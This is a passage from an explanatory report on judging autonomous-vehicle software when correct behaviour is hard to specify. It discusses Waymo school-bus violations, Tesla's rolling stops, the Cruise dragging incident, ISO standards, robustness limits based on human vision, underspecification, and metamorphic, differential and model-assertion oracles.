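At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. If citations had been the only violations, a tester driving 100,000 ordinary miles would have had about an 8% chance of seeing one. The actual violation rate was higher, since not every violation led to a citation. Miles are also a poor measure here, because a car can break this rule only when it meets a stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met one. A tester who put a bus in every simulated run would probably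 have found the fault much sooner, if the oracle included the bus rule.

### What happened after the fix

The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving when pupils travel. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January 2026 the district's count had reached 23, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

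The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, describes one of these later incidents in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

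A rule check that took the assistant's answer as true would have accepted this run, because the rule wouldn't have applied. The evidence against the car came from cameras on the bus, which film vehicles passing its stop arms.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A filter like NAVSIM's, which waives any violation that the human driver in the recording also committed, could have waived the Waymo car's violation if the recording had come from one of those five. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided to go ahead with the December recall.

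In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the company said the fix was complete. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The January incident suggests more than one cause, since a wrong answer from a person is a different fault from the one Waymo had corrected. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

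### A rolling stop by design

Some Tesla cars rolled through stop signs because the company had programmed them to. In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" function to a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance system. The function let a car drive through a junction with stop signs on every road without stopping, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h).

Tesla listed seven conditions for a car to go through a stop sign without stopping fully in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The owner had to have switched the function on, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be below 5.6 mph already. The car also had to have good visibility, with no relevant moving cars detected nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. No road into the junction could have a speed limit above 30 mph. If any condition failed, the car made a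 full stop.

In effect, Tesla had written an exception into the rule:

always (car crosses the line and not (all seven conditions hold) ⇒ car has stopped).

An oracle based on Tesla's specification would have accepted these crossings, because the software was doing what its designers intended, while one based on traffic law would have rejected them unless its speed threshold for "stopped" was high enough to include them. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the car slowed to about 2 mph and that "there were no safety issues", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). A check that counts any speed below 8 km/h as a stop would pass a car at 2 mph (3.2 km/h) but fail one at 5.6 mph (9.0 km/h).

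The function relied on the car's detector to establish that a junction was empty. If the detector missed a cyclist, the car could roll through without the stop that would have given both of them more time. Musk's argument was reasonable for junctions that really were empty, where a slow roll is unlikely to hurt anyone.

The function was in use for 15 months, and Tesla said it knew of no collisions, injuries or field reports related to it. Owners had chosen the setting themselves, so few had a reason to complain. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable the function in 53,822 vehicles.

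The incomplete stops continued after that. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with FSD. The reasons Fortune (2023) listed included failing to come to a complete stop, going straight from a turn-only lane and not always following speed limits.

### Tesla and the red lights

NHTSA opened a broader investigation of FSD on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. The investigation was based on 58 reports of traffic violations, including 44 complaints to the agency. Fourteen of the 58 involved a collision or fire, and 23 people were injured. A check for collisions alone would have missed at least the 44 incidents that involved neither a collision nor a fire.

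| Alleged violation | Complaints | Media reports | Company collision reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a junction on red, or misreading the light | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Entering oncoming lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a straight-only lane | 6 | 1 | 4 |

*Counts from NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Some reports appear in more than one row.*

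The last row includes the same turn-only lane error that Tesla had recalled cars for in 2023.

A red-light rule is among the easiest to write as a formula, but some of these incidents would be hard for a check inside the car to catch. Some drivers complained that FSD had not detected or displayed the light correctly, and a check that relied on the same perception could repeat the mistake. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address it there.

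FSD also requires a driver who watches the road and takes over when necessary. If FSD starts to cross on red and the driver brakes in time, the trace shows a car that obeyed the light. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) therefore includes attempted violations in its definition of the suspected defect. To catch those, an oracle has to check what the software planned to do as well as where the car went. The agency is also examining whether drivers had enough warning to step in, which a traffic-law check would not measure.

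By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 collision reports. It asked Tesla for every related incident the company knew of. Tesla replied in January that its keyword searches had returned many irrelevant records and that staff still had 8,313 to read by hand, at about 300 a day, according to the agency's published log of extensions. NHTSA moved the deadline to 23 February and then to 9 March (Electrek, 2026). Keyword search is a natural way to find complaints, so Tesla's use of it doesn't show whether the company also runs rule checks on the driving data itself.

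### Cruise and the pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The second car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and published their findings in January 2024. The car had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which its software was meant to move it out of traffic. Doing so normally protects the passengers and everyone behind. The car had briefly detected the woman's legs but had not classified or tracked them as a person.

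A collision oracle would have rejected this run, but for the first impact. An oracle that excuses unavoidable collisions might have forgiven that impact, because another driver had thrown her in front of the car. If the test had ended there, it would never have reached the part that Cruise's software got wrong. A rule such as

always (collision ⇒ eventually, car is out of traffic)

would have been worse than useless, since it is satisfied by the movement that dragged her. The missing rule was that the car must not move while someone may be underneath it, and it had to rank above clearing the lane. A check inside the car could not have applied even that rule, because the car had lost track of her.

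California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November the company recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so they would stay still after a collision like this one. It estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few companies could expect to encounter such a case by chance in road testing, so someone would have had to anticipate it.

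### How violations come to light

If a car hits something, there is usually damage, and often a police report or an insurance claim. A standing NHTSA order also requires companies to report certain collisions involving automated driving. A car that runs a red light and hits nothing leaves none of this evidence, so the violation goes unknown unless somebody notices it.

In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded most of the incidents, and the school district passed the recordings to the police. In Atlanta, the incident came to light through a news report. Waymo's own monitoring found the first incident that the company later linked to its fault, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. For Tesla, NHTSA relied largely on complaints, and its published list of media evidence consists of three articles, from MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes. Members of the public can also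 petition the agency. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes a petition that covers about 1,000 vehicles.

Police tickets were long an unreliable record of driverless cars' violations in California, because a traffic ticket there needed a driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, under a state law passed in 2024, Assembly Bill 1777, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, stating the alleged violation and when and where it happened. The company must send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the department controls the company's permit to operate. The department now gets a record of violations in which nothing was hit, though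 only of those an officer was there to see.

### What these cases leave out

Counts from such sources partly measure how closely people were watching. Austin's 19 violations and the six that Atlanta's schools recorded do not show that Waymo cars drove worse in Austin, because the two districts may have had different numbers of cameras, buses and Waymo cars. Austin's counts also differ between sources. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (from the blog Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that NHTSA's November filing lists eight citations from the Austin district and marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

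The Tesla figures have a different bias. Companies must report certain collisions, while complaints are voluntary, so collisions probably make up a larger share of the reports than of all violations. The share of 14 in 58 therefore doesn't show how often running a red light ends in a collision.

Companies also control much of the evidence. Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors in 2024 that its written report to NHTSA about the San Francisco collision had left out that its car dragged a pedestrian. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about those deaths.

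The files cover testing least. Waymo wrote in its recall report that it released the school-bus fix after "successful validation", but didn't describe the tests or the oracle used to judge the results. NHTSA asked Waymo and Tesla for their tests and criteria, and asked Waymo how it monitors whether its cars obey the signals on buses. Without the answers, an outsider can't tell whether Waymo had no check for passing a stopped bus, had one that counted a brief stop as correct, or had a good one but never ran it on a scene where the software treated the car as being in the way.

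## Why can correct behaviour of a learned component not simply be written down?

The school-bus rule that Waymo's cars broke is easy to write down: a car must not pass a bus ahead while the bus is showing its stop signals. But for the car to follow it, a learned component must first recognise the bus and its signals in camera pictures, each a grid of a few million numbers for colour and brightness. Nobody has a formula that takes those numbers and returns "bus" for every bus and for nothing else.

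It is also hard to write a rule for detecting pedestrians. A person may be sitting in a wheelchair, carrying a mattress or standing behind a parked car with only her head showing. The pixel values differ greatly between these images, but the system should detect a pedestrian in each. Developers use learning for this task because they could not write the rule, so testers do not have one to use as an oracle.

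Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, show the contrast with an automatic emergency brake. For the whole car, the requirement fits in one formula:

always (car is moving ⇒ distance to any object > Δ),

where Δ is a minimum safe distance. For the network that finds the objects, they consider a formal specification very hard to write, if not impossible.

### How the car-safety standard depends on specifications

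ISO 26262, first published in November 2011, is an international standard for preventing dangerous failures of electronics and software in cars. It assumes that developers can describe each part before they build it. They start with safety goals for the vehicle, derive requirements for the system and then for each software unit, and test every level against its own description. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, quote a clause that requires a unit's specification to describe the unit's behaviour "to the level of detail necessary" for implementing it.

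Writing down the correct behaviour works well for a unit that calculates speed from how fast a wheel turns. If the wheel's circumference is 2 metres and it turns 10 times a second, the unit should return 20 m/s, and a tester can check any other case in the same way.

In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues from the inspection company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts maker Bosch argued that the chain breaks when a system has to interpret its surroundings. They compare object recognition with an airbag, which should open in an accident and stay closed otherwise. Designers commonly define "accident" as an acceleration above some threshold. That definition is too simple. In one case that reached a court, a pothole produced enough acceleration to open the airbag, which caused an accident. But the definition existed before anyone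 built the airbag, so engineers could at least study in advance where it would go wrong.

Developers build object recognition from examples instead of a definition. Even thousands of hours of labelled driving cover only a tiny part of what a car might meet, and the labels don't specify correct behaviour for the rest. A model can fit the examples and still be wrong about other cases, just as a straight line can pass close to a few points on a wave and be far from it elsewhere. A program that handles all the examples correctly counts as correct software, even if it later endangers people. Spanfelner and colleagues add that testing every neuron in an untrained network shows only that each neuron works as specified, not whether the car will meet its safety goals.

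*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) found that about 40% of the standard's 34 techniques for single software units make no sense for a trained network. One of these forbids programmers to use the same variable name for several purposes, but a network has no variable names. This part of the problem looks fixable, since the standard could require the purpose behind each technique, such as making the program easier to understand, instead of the technique itself.

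Their more serious objection is that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable". They cite psychological research suggesting that rules capture human categories only partly, and that people also need examples. A complete rule could still exist. In a sense, every trained network is one, because its weights determine an answer for every possible picture. But nobody can read millions of weights and tell whether they describe pedestrians correctly, so such a rule is no use as a standard.

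Salay and colleagues recommend conventional programming for whatever developers can specify fully. For the rest, they would require a partial specification instead of a complete one.

### Specifying part of the behaviour

Sometimes developers can replace a requirement that is hard to specify with an easier one. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete definition, but Salay and Czarnecki think that developers could specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and meet it with radar, laser scanners and ordinary programming. A car that stops for every obstacle also stops for every pedestrian. The easier requirement is not enough if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and needs to know which one is a person. It may also be harder to meet than it sounds. In the DriveFuzz tests, the car that stopped for ever at the bottom of a hill had mistaken the road for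 an obstacle.

Where developers can't avoid the word "pedestrian", they can still state conditions that every answer must meet. For a component F, such a condition has the form

for every input I: pre(I) ⇒ post(I, F(I)).

A specification requires that if an input satisfies one condition, the input and output together satisfy another. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each input, while a partial one may allow several.

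Salay and Czarnecki give two example conditions for a pedestrian detector. An upright figure with a properly connected head, torso, two arms and two legs is sufficient for a "yes", and a height of less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) is necessary. An oracle built from both conditions would reject a detector that missed such a figure or labelled a tall lamp post a pedestrian. But neither condition settles whether a woman in a wheelchair is a pedestrian, so the oracle couldn't catch a detector that missed her, and a detector may well be more likely to miss her than someone walking upright.

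Both conditions have exceptions. A shop mannequin has the right limbs, and a man with a child on his shoulders can be taller than 2.4 metres. Salay and Czarnecki therefore say only that the conditions are very likely to hold, and they suggest adding context, such as a rule that no figure in a shop window counts. The 2017 paper had set the height limit at 9 feet.

A computer also has to determine whether a picture meets the condition. "Leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian", which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. It is also easy to leave out details when writing the condition in logic. Their own formula for the upright figure omits the upright posture and doesn't require the head to be attached to the body.

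The height limit is more practical, because a laser scanner can measure an object's height without knowing what the object is. Such conditions can be used to screen training data for mistakes, guide training, or flag impossible answers when checked inside the car.

Another way around the grounding problem is to use a second network to supply the meaning of the undefined word. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls this a specification network. A tester could require a driving network to choose "decelerate" whenever the specification network finds a stop sign. Regulators or inspection bodies might publish such networks as references. A specification network makes the rule checkable, but the check inherits that network's mistakes, just as a check inside the car inherits the mistakes of the car's perception.

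### Rules about how answers should change

A tester can also specify how a change in the input should affect the output. If g is a change that shouldn't matter, such as moving everything in the picture one pixel to the right, the rule is

F(g(I)) = F(I).

Seshia and colleagues list several properties of this kind. Under monotonicity, a bank's network that approves a loan for one applicant should also approve it for another who has a higher income and is otherwise identical. Some definitions of fairness require similar applicants to get similar answers. Robustness requires that small disturbances leave a label unchanged. For a picture x and a disturbance δ, its simplest form is

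size of δ < β ⇒ f(x + δ) = f(x).

To check such a rule, an oracle has to compare two runs of the network, whereas a speed check needs only one drive.

If the rule with limit β has to hold for every picture, it requires some wrong answers. Ten thousand changes, each too small to notice, can turn a photograph of a pedestrian into one of an empty street. If none of these changes may alter the answer, the answer for the empty street must still be "pedestrian". The one-pixel rule has the same defect, since enough shifts to the right move the pedestrian out of the picture.

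A usable rule therefore has to limit the total change from a starting picture. Many researchers have set that limit so low that people can barely see the difference. This is safe, but it leaves out frost, glare and darkness, which change a picture a great deal without hiding the car in it. To set a higher limit, someone has to find out how much distortion is too much.

### Taking the limit from human eyesight

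Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a change to a picture that doesn't affect a person's decision about it shouldn't affect the machine's either. They measured how much a picture can change before people's decisions are affected.

They first needed a measure of distortion. The same brightness setting can reveal an object in a dark picture and wash it out in a light one, so the setting itself is a poor guide. The team instead used a score called visual information fidelity, which estimates how much of a picture's quality survives, with 1 meaning no loss. The visual change between an original x and its distorted version x′ is

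Δ(x, x′) = 1 − fidelity(x, x′),

or 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. Two requirements follow for each type of distortion:

- Correctness: accuracy on distorted pictures with Δ ≤ t_c must be at least as high as on the originals.
- Consistency: among distorted pictures with Δ ≤ t_p, the share that keep the label of their original must be at least as high as among pictures that have barely changed.

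The limits t_c and t_p come from human performance. A consistency test needs no labels, because it compares the system only with itself.

The paper illustrates both requirements with three photographs of cars, each altered at two levels of brightness change. ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, correctly classified one of the three originals and two of the six altered pictures. It passed the correctness requirement because its accuracy hadn't fallen, even though it got most of the cars wrong, so a developer would need a separate requirement for accuracy on clear pictures. It failed the consistency requirement because it kept its original label for all three slightly altered pictures but for only five of the six overall.

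To find the limits, the team recruited about 2,000 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a screen of visual noise, and the participant said whether the picture showed a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The team used eight types of distortion, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness, with 1,000 pairs of original and distorted pictures for each. Five people judged every picture, which gave 80,000 answers. The team sorted the answers by visual change and looked for the point where human performance dropped significantly below its starting level.

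For frost, that point was 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for consistency. A system that recognises cars should therefore be as accurate on frosted pictures as on clear ones, up to a visual change of 0.84. For random changes of colour, both limits were 0.48, and for a camera out of focus they were 0.98 and 0.94. People could still pick out the cars in out-of-focus pictures at 0.98, although that value suggests that almost nothing of the picture survives. The same value evidently doesn't mean the same difficulty for every distortion, so each type needs its own experiment.

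The limits also depend on the pictures. In a second experiment with small, low-resolution images, the correctness limit for frost was 0.61. The curves hardly changed when the team recalculated them from random subsets of the first experiment. A developer could therefore reuse the limits for similar pictures, but probably not for a different camera.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this result sounds worse than it is. On noisy pictures, ResNet50's accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points, from 99.53% to 99.08%. To pass, the drop plus a margin of error had to be zero or less. The margin was 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1 point, so ResNet50 would have needed an accuracy of about 100.5% on the noisy pictures. Larger batches of test pictures would have reduced the margin.

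The sizes of the drops are more informative. They ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 points for networks tested on the normal photographs and from 0.8 to 8 points for those tested on the low-resolution ones.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, repeated the comparison with 7,718 people, 14 distortions and 16 categories of object. They covered the whole range from an untouched picture to an unrecognisable one, and scored each network by

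1 − (average human lead) / (average human accuracy),

counting the lead as zero wherever the network was ahead. If people average 80% and lead by an average of 8 points, the network scores 0.9. No network fully matched people across the range, although a few were slightly ahead at certain levels of distortion. All of these networks are several years behind current ones, so the gap may have narrowed since.

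The human limit is a lenient requirement for driving in one respect, because the participants saw a still picture for a fifth of a second, while a driver who is unsure about a shape in the fog can watch it for a second or two and see it move. The method also covers only distortions of the image itself, such as noise and blur, so it gives no limit for a pedestrian who is half hidden by a van or in an unusual posture.

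### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers usually settle for a set of examples and a target accuracy on pictures held back from training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such a target leaves much of a network's behaviour undetermined. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on the held-back data. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because 3 and 7 solve it as well as 5 and 5.

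The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same data with the same settings. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights, among other things. The team then tested them on ordinary pictures, heavily distorted ones, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (points) |
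|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

*Results from D'Amour and colleagues.*

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied over 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on distorted ones. A larger and more accurate type of network had the same problem. The accuracy of its copies varied by 0.1 points on ordinary pictures and by 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

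Average accuracy can also hide differences between networks. On ObjectNet the copies had nearly the same accuracy, but any two of them gave different answers for about 51% of the pictures, compared with 16% for ordinary pictures. Some of this disagreement is to be expected, since the networks were wrong three times in four and two networks can give different wrong answers for the same picture.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a medical system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten versions that differed only in their random starting point varied more in performance on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A hospital that used such a camera might get a good version or a poor one, and the usual test score wouldn't show which.

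Underspecification differs from the problem of misleading training data. One skin-cancer network learned to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Training on such data rewards the shortcut, so every network trained on it is likely to learn it, and a developer could find the cause by inspecting the pictures. In underspecification, both good and bad solutions fit the data, and chance determines which one the developer gets. A test result therefore applies only to the particular trained network that was tested. If a company retrains its pedestrian detector, even on the same recordings, it can't assume that the new version will behave like the old one in snow.

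Partial specifications are useful here even though they don't define a pedestrian. A developer who trains ten equally accurate detectors can keep the one that handles frost best. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that such requirements need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

### Which component was at fault?

Testers can avoid defining a pedestrian by judging only the car, but a violation doesn't identify the part that caused it. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a pedestrian. The detector reports her at 20 metres, the planner takes half a second to react, and the brakes slow the car by 6 m/s². The car needs

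13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 23 metres

to stop, so it hits her. It would have stopped in time if the detector had reported her at 25 metres, or if the planner had reacted in 0.2 seconds. The rule "do not hit pedestrians" doesn't say which of the two was too slow. That takes a requirement for each component, such as "report every pedestrian by 25 metres", and the undefined word is back.

A tester can partly trace a failure by replacing one component at a time. If the car stops when the simulator supplies the pedestrian's true position from the start, the detector is the likely cause. But the planner may also be at fault, because a good planner should cope with imperfect information. Seshia and colleagues have used a rule for the whole car to narrow down which pictures to test. They describe the result as guidance on where to search for failures, but it doesn't specify what the network should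 do.

Conversely, a perception error may not affect how the car drives. If a detector labels a cyclist a pedestrian, the car may still brake correctly. Salay and Czarnecki note that if only an object's position matters for safety, developers needn't apply the same rigour to its label. Spanfelner and colleagues point out that even unintended emergency braking sometimes endangers nobody.

How much an error matters can change from one moment to the next. A car that brakes for a phantom obstacle annoys its passengers if the road is empty, but could kill them if a lorry is close behind. A tester therefore can't sort a detector's mistakes into harmless and dangerous ones from the images alone. Manas and colleagues likewise found that combining unreliable perception with legal rules causes major difficulties.

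### What standards and laws ask for instead

Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to cover systems that are dangerous even when nothing has malfunctioned. The International Organization for Standardization dealt with this mainly in a separate standard, ISO 21448, which it published in full in 2022. Developers who follow it look for situations in which the system works as designed but still behaves dangerously, such as when low sun blinds a camera, and then have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from late 2024, addresses AI components in road vehicles. It covers the choice and quality of training data and the behaviour of the trained component but, like ISO 21448, does not define what a pedestrian is.

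Lawmakers have set the standard for the whole vehicle by comparing it with a human driver. In January 2026 a United Nations working party adopted a draft regulation requiring an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). On 24 June the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such rules, lists it as number 185.

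Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same phrase. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

The word "careful" makes this more demanding than a comparison with average drivers. More than a third of the vehicles in the German motorway recordings broke a lenient safe-distance rule, so a car that matched typical behaviour could fall well short. But "careful driver" is like "pedestrian" in that people recognise clear cases without being able to state a complete rule. British courts have long applied the phrase to individual incidents to decide whether someone drove carelessly. A computer needs a model of a careful driver, and the choice of model affects the verdict, as it did in the simulated collisions that Xiao and colleagues replayed.

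The UN regulation therefore relies heavily on evidence about how the manufacturer works. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News (2026), it must also run an audited safety management system, show that its simulators are credible, record safety-relevant data in every vehicle and monitor how the vehicles perform in service. Monitoring can reveal that the detector tends to miss a kind of pedestrian nobody thought to specify, but only after the cars have begun to encounter such people on the road.

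## What else can judge a learned component when there are no labels?

A tester can notice when a pedestrian detector's reports conflict, even without knowing what it should report. The detector may find a pedestrian in sunshine but miss her in drizzle, or find her in one video frame and lose her in the next. A second detector may find someone the first one missed. Several oracles check for conflicts like these without labels. Others use a model as the judge, such as a computer model of an attentive driver or an AI model that examines the scene.

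### Comparing two runs of one system

A metamorphic relation, the most common oracle in the papers that Riccio and colleagues reviewed, is a rule about how a program's output should respond to a known change in its input, like the one-pixel rule for pictures. For a steering network, one such rule is that adding light rain to the picture should hardly change the steering angle. If x is the original picture, x′ is the rainy version and f gives the steering angle, the relation is

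|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance chosen by the tester. If the network steers 4° left in the dry picture and 9° right in the rainy one, at least one answer is wrong.

*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) cites a well-known example by Zhou and Sun, who in 2019 reported a test of how Apollo finds obstacles in laser-scanner data. The scanner records the surroundings as a cloud of points. Apollo discards the points outside the road area, and a neural network looks for obstacles among the rest. A few stray points outside the road, such as those from dust or an insect, should therefore never make an obstacle on the road disappear. If O is the set of obstacles Apollo finds in the original data and O′ is the set it finds after the change, the relation is

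O ⊆ O′.

Zhou and Sun ran three experiments with 1,000 recorded frames each, adding 10, 100 or 1,000 random points outside the road area. A frame normally contains more than 100,000 points. Apollo detected fewer obstacles in 2.7% of frames with 10 extra points, 12.1% with 100 and 33.5% with 1,000. In one frame, ten extra points were enough to make it miss a pedestrian it had previously detected. Apollo's developers confirmed the problem and suggested training the network on similarly altered data.

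These rates don't measure how often a car would fail to brake. Some of the lost obstacles may have been false detections. The test also left out Apollo's tracking stage, which might keep track of an obstacle when the detector loses it for one frame. On the other hand, Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles. If the detector lost a pedestrian and reported a car that wasn't there, the total stayed the same and the frame passed.

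Other tests have found similar weaknesses. *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (Zhang, Towey and colleagues, 2023) changed the brightness of parts of a scene and got inconsistent results from Apollo's camera-based detector. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) tested five laser-scanner detectors, including one from Apollo, and found that removing as few as two points could noticeably reduce performance.

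A system that is wrong in the same way both times passes a metamorphic test. A detector that never reports anything satisfies O ⊆ O′ because both sets are empty, and a steering network that always drives straight ahead satisfies the rain relation even on a bend. Relations that require the output to change can catch some of these faults. For example, a detector that reports nothing would fail the test suggested in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020), which inserts a car into a picture and checks that the detector reports it.

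False alarms occur when the change affects the right answer more than the tester expected. A car should slow down in heavy rain, so a relation that required the same speed with and without rain would reject correct driving. In one simulated drone test, researchers rotated everything in the scene except the sun. A shadow then fell on the landing pad, and the drone had trouble landing. The failure revealed a real weakness in the drone's vision, but the relation was valid only if the two scenes were equivalent, and the shadow made them different.

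### Comparing two systems

Differential testing gives the same input to several systems that do the same job and looks for disagreements. If one detector reports a pedestrian and another reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong.

Kang and colleagues compared a camera detector with a laser-scanner detector on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Their program projected the laser detector's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image and checked whether they matched the camera detector's boxes. They inspected 50 randomly chosen flagged cases, and 98% contained a real error.

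That figure is high partly because errors were easy to find. Before retraining, the camera detector scored only 10.6 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. Two good detectors would disagree less often, and more of their disagreements might be harmless, such as small differences in where they draw a box.

A disagreement doesn't show which system is wrong. In one of the team's examples, both were wrong: the camera detector missed a car and the laser detector overestimated the size of a truck. Adding a third system allows a majority vote, but the majority can be wrong too. In planning, two different answers can both be right. If one planner waits behind a stopped lorry and another passes it safely, differential testing reports a disagreement even though neither planner is wrong.

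Systems trained on the same data may also make the same mistakes, which comparing their outputs can't reveal. If two detectors each miss 500 of 10,000 pedestrians and their misses are unrelated, they both miss the same person about 25 times and disagree on about 950 people. But if neither detector saw a wheelchair in training, they might both miss the same 400 wheelchair users. If their other misses don't overlap, they disagree on only 200 people, so the comparison exposes far fewer errors even though each detector still misses 500 people.

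Networks trained on the same data can share many errors. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 such networks, and on the ObjectNet pictures, any two of them agreed about 49% of the time but were each right only about 26% of the time. They must therefore have given the same wrong answer on at least 23% of the pictures.

Two detectors should make fewer of the same mistakes if they use different sensors, because low sun can blind a camera without affecting a laser scanner in the same way. Using different sensors helps less if both detectors learned from labels that left out the same half-hidden pedestrians.

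### Outputs that cannot all be right

A tester with only one system can check whether its outputs make sense together. Kang and colleagues call such a check a model assertion. It is a short program that examines a model's inputs and outputs and returns a number for how serious any problem seems, or 0 if it finds none.

One of their assertions checks for flicker. If a detector finds a car in the first and third frames of a video but not in the second, it has probably missed the car, since cars don't vanish for a fraction of a second. The tester sets a time T, and the program flags any object that disappears and returns within T seconds. Another assertion flags three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily, which usually means the detector has counted one vehicle several times. The team applied the same idea to heart recordings, flagging any diagnosis that changed and changed back within 30 seconds,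 because medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose the condition.

Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. The team inspected 50 flagged cases for each assertion, and at least 88% contained a real model error. Some of these errors were among the detector's most confident answers, so checking only for low confidence would have missed them.

When a car's box was flagged for flickering, the program could fill in the missing box from the neighbouring frames. Training on these corrections raised a traffic-camera detector's accuracy score from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels.

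A high share of correct flags doesn't show how many errors the assertions miss, but a smaller experiment on human labels gives some idea. The team paid a labelling company to mark the vehicles in 1,000 video frames and then checked all 469 resulting boxes by hand. Thirty-two were labelled with the wrong type of vehicle. An assertion that each vehicle should keep the same label from frame to frame caught four of these errors.

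The other 28 errors may have been consistent across frames. If annotators call a van a truck in every frame, the assertion finds nothing wrong. It also can't catch a mislabelled vehicle that appears in only one labelled frame, because it has no other label to compare. Consistency checks have the same problem with missing labels, which Penquitt and colleagues found in large numbers in street images. A check can find a missed pedestrian only if annotators labelled that person in nearby frames.

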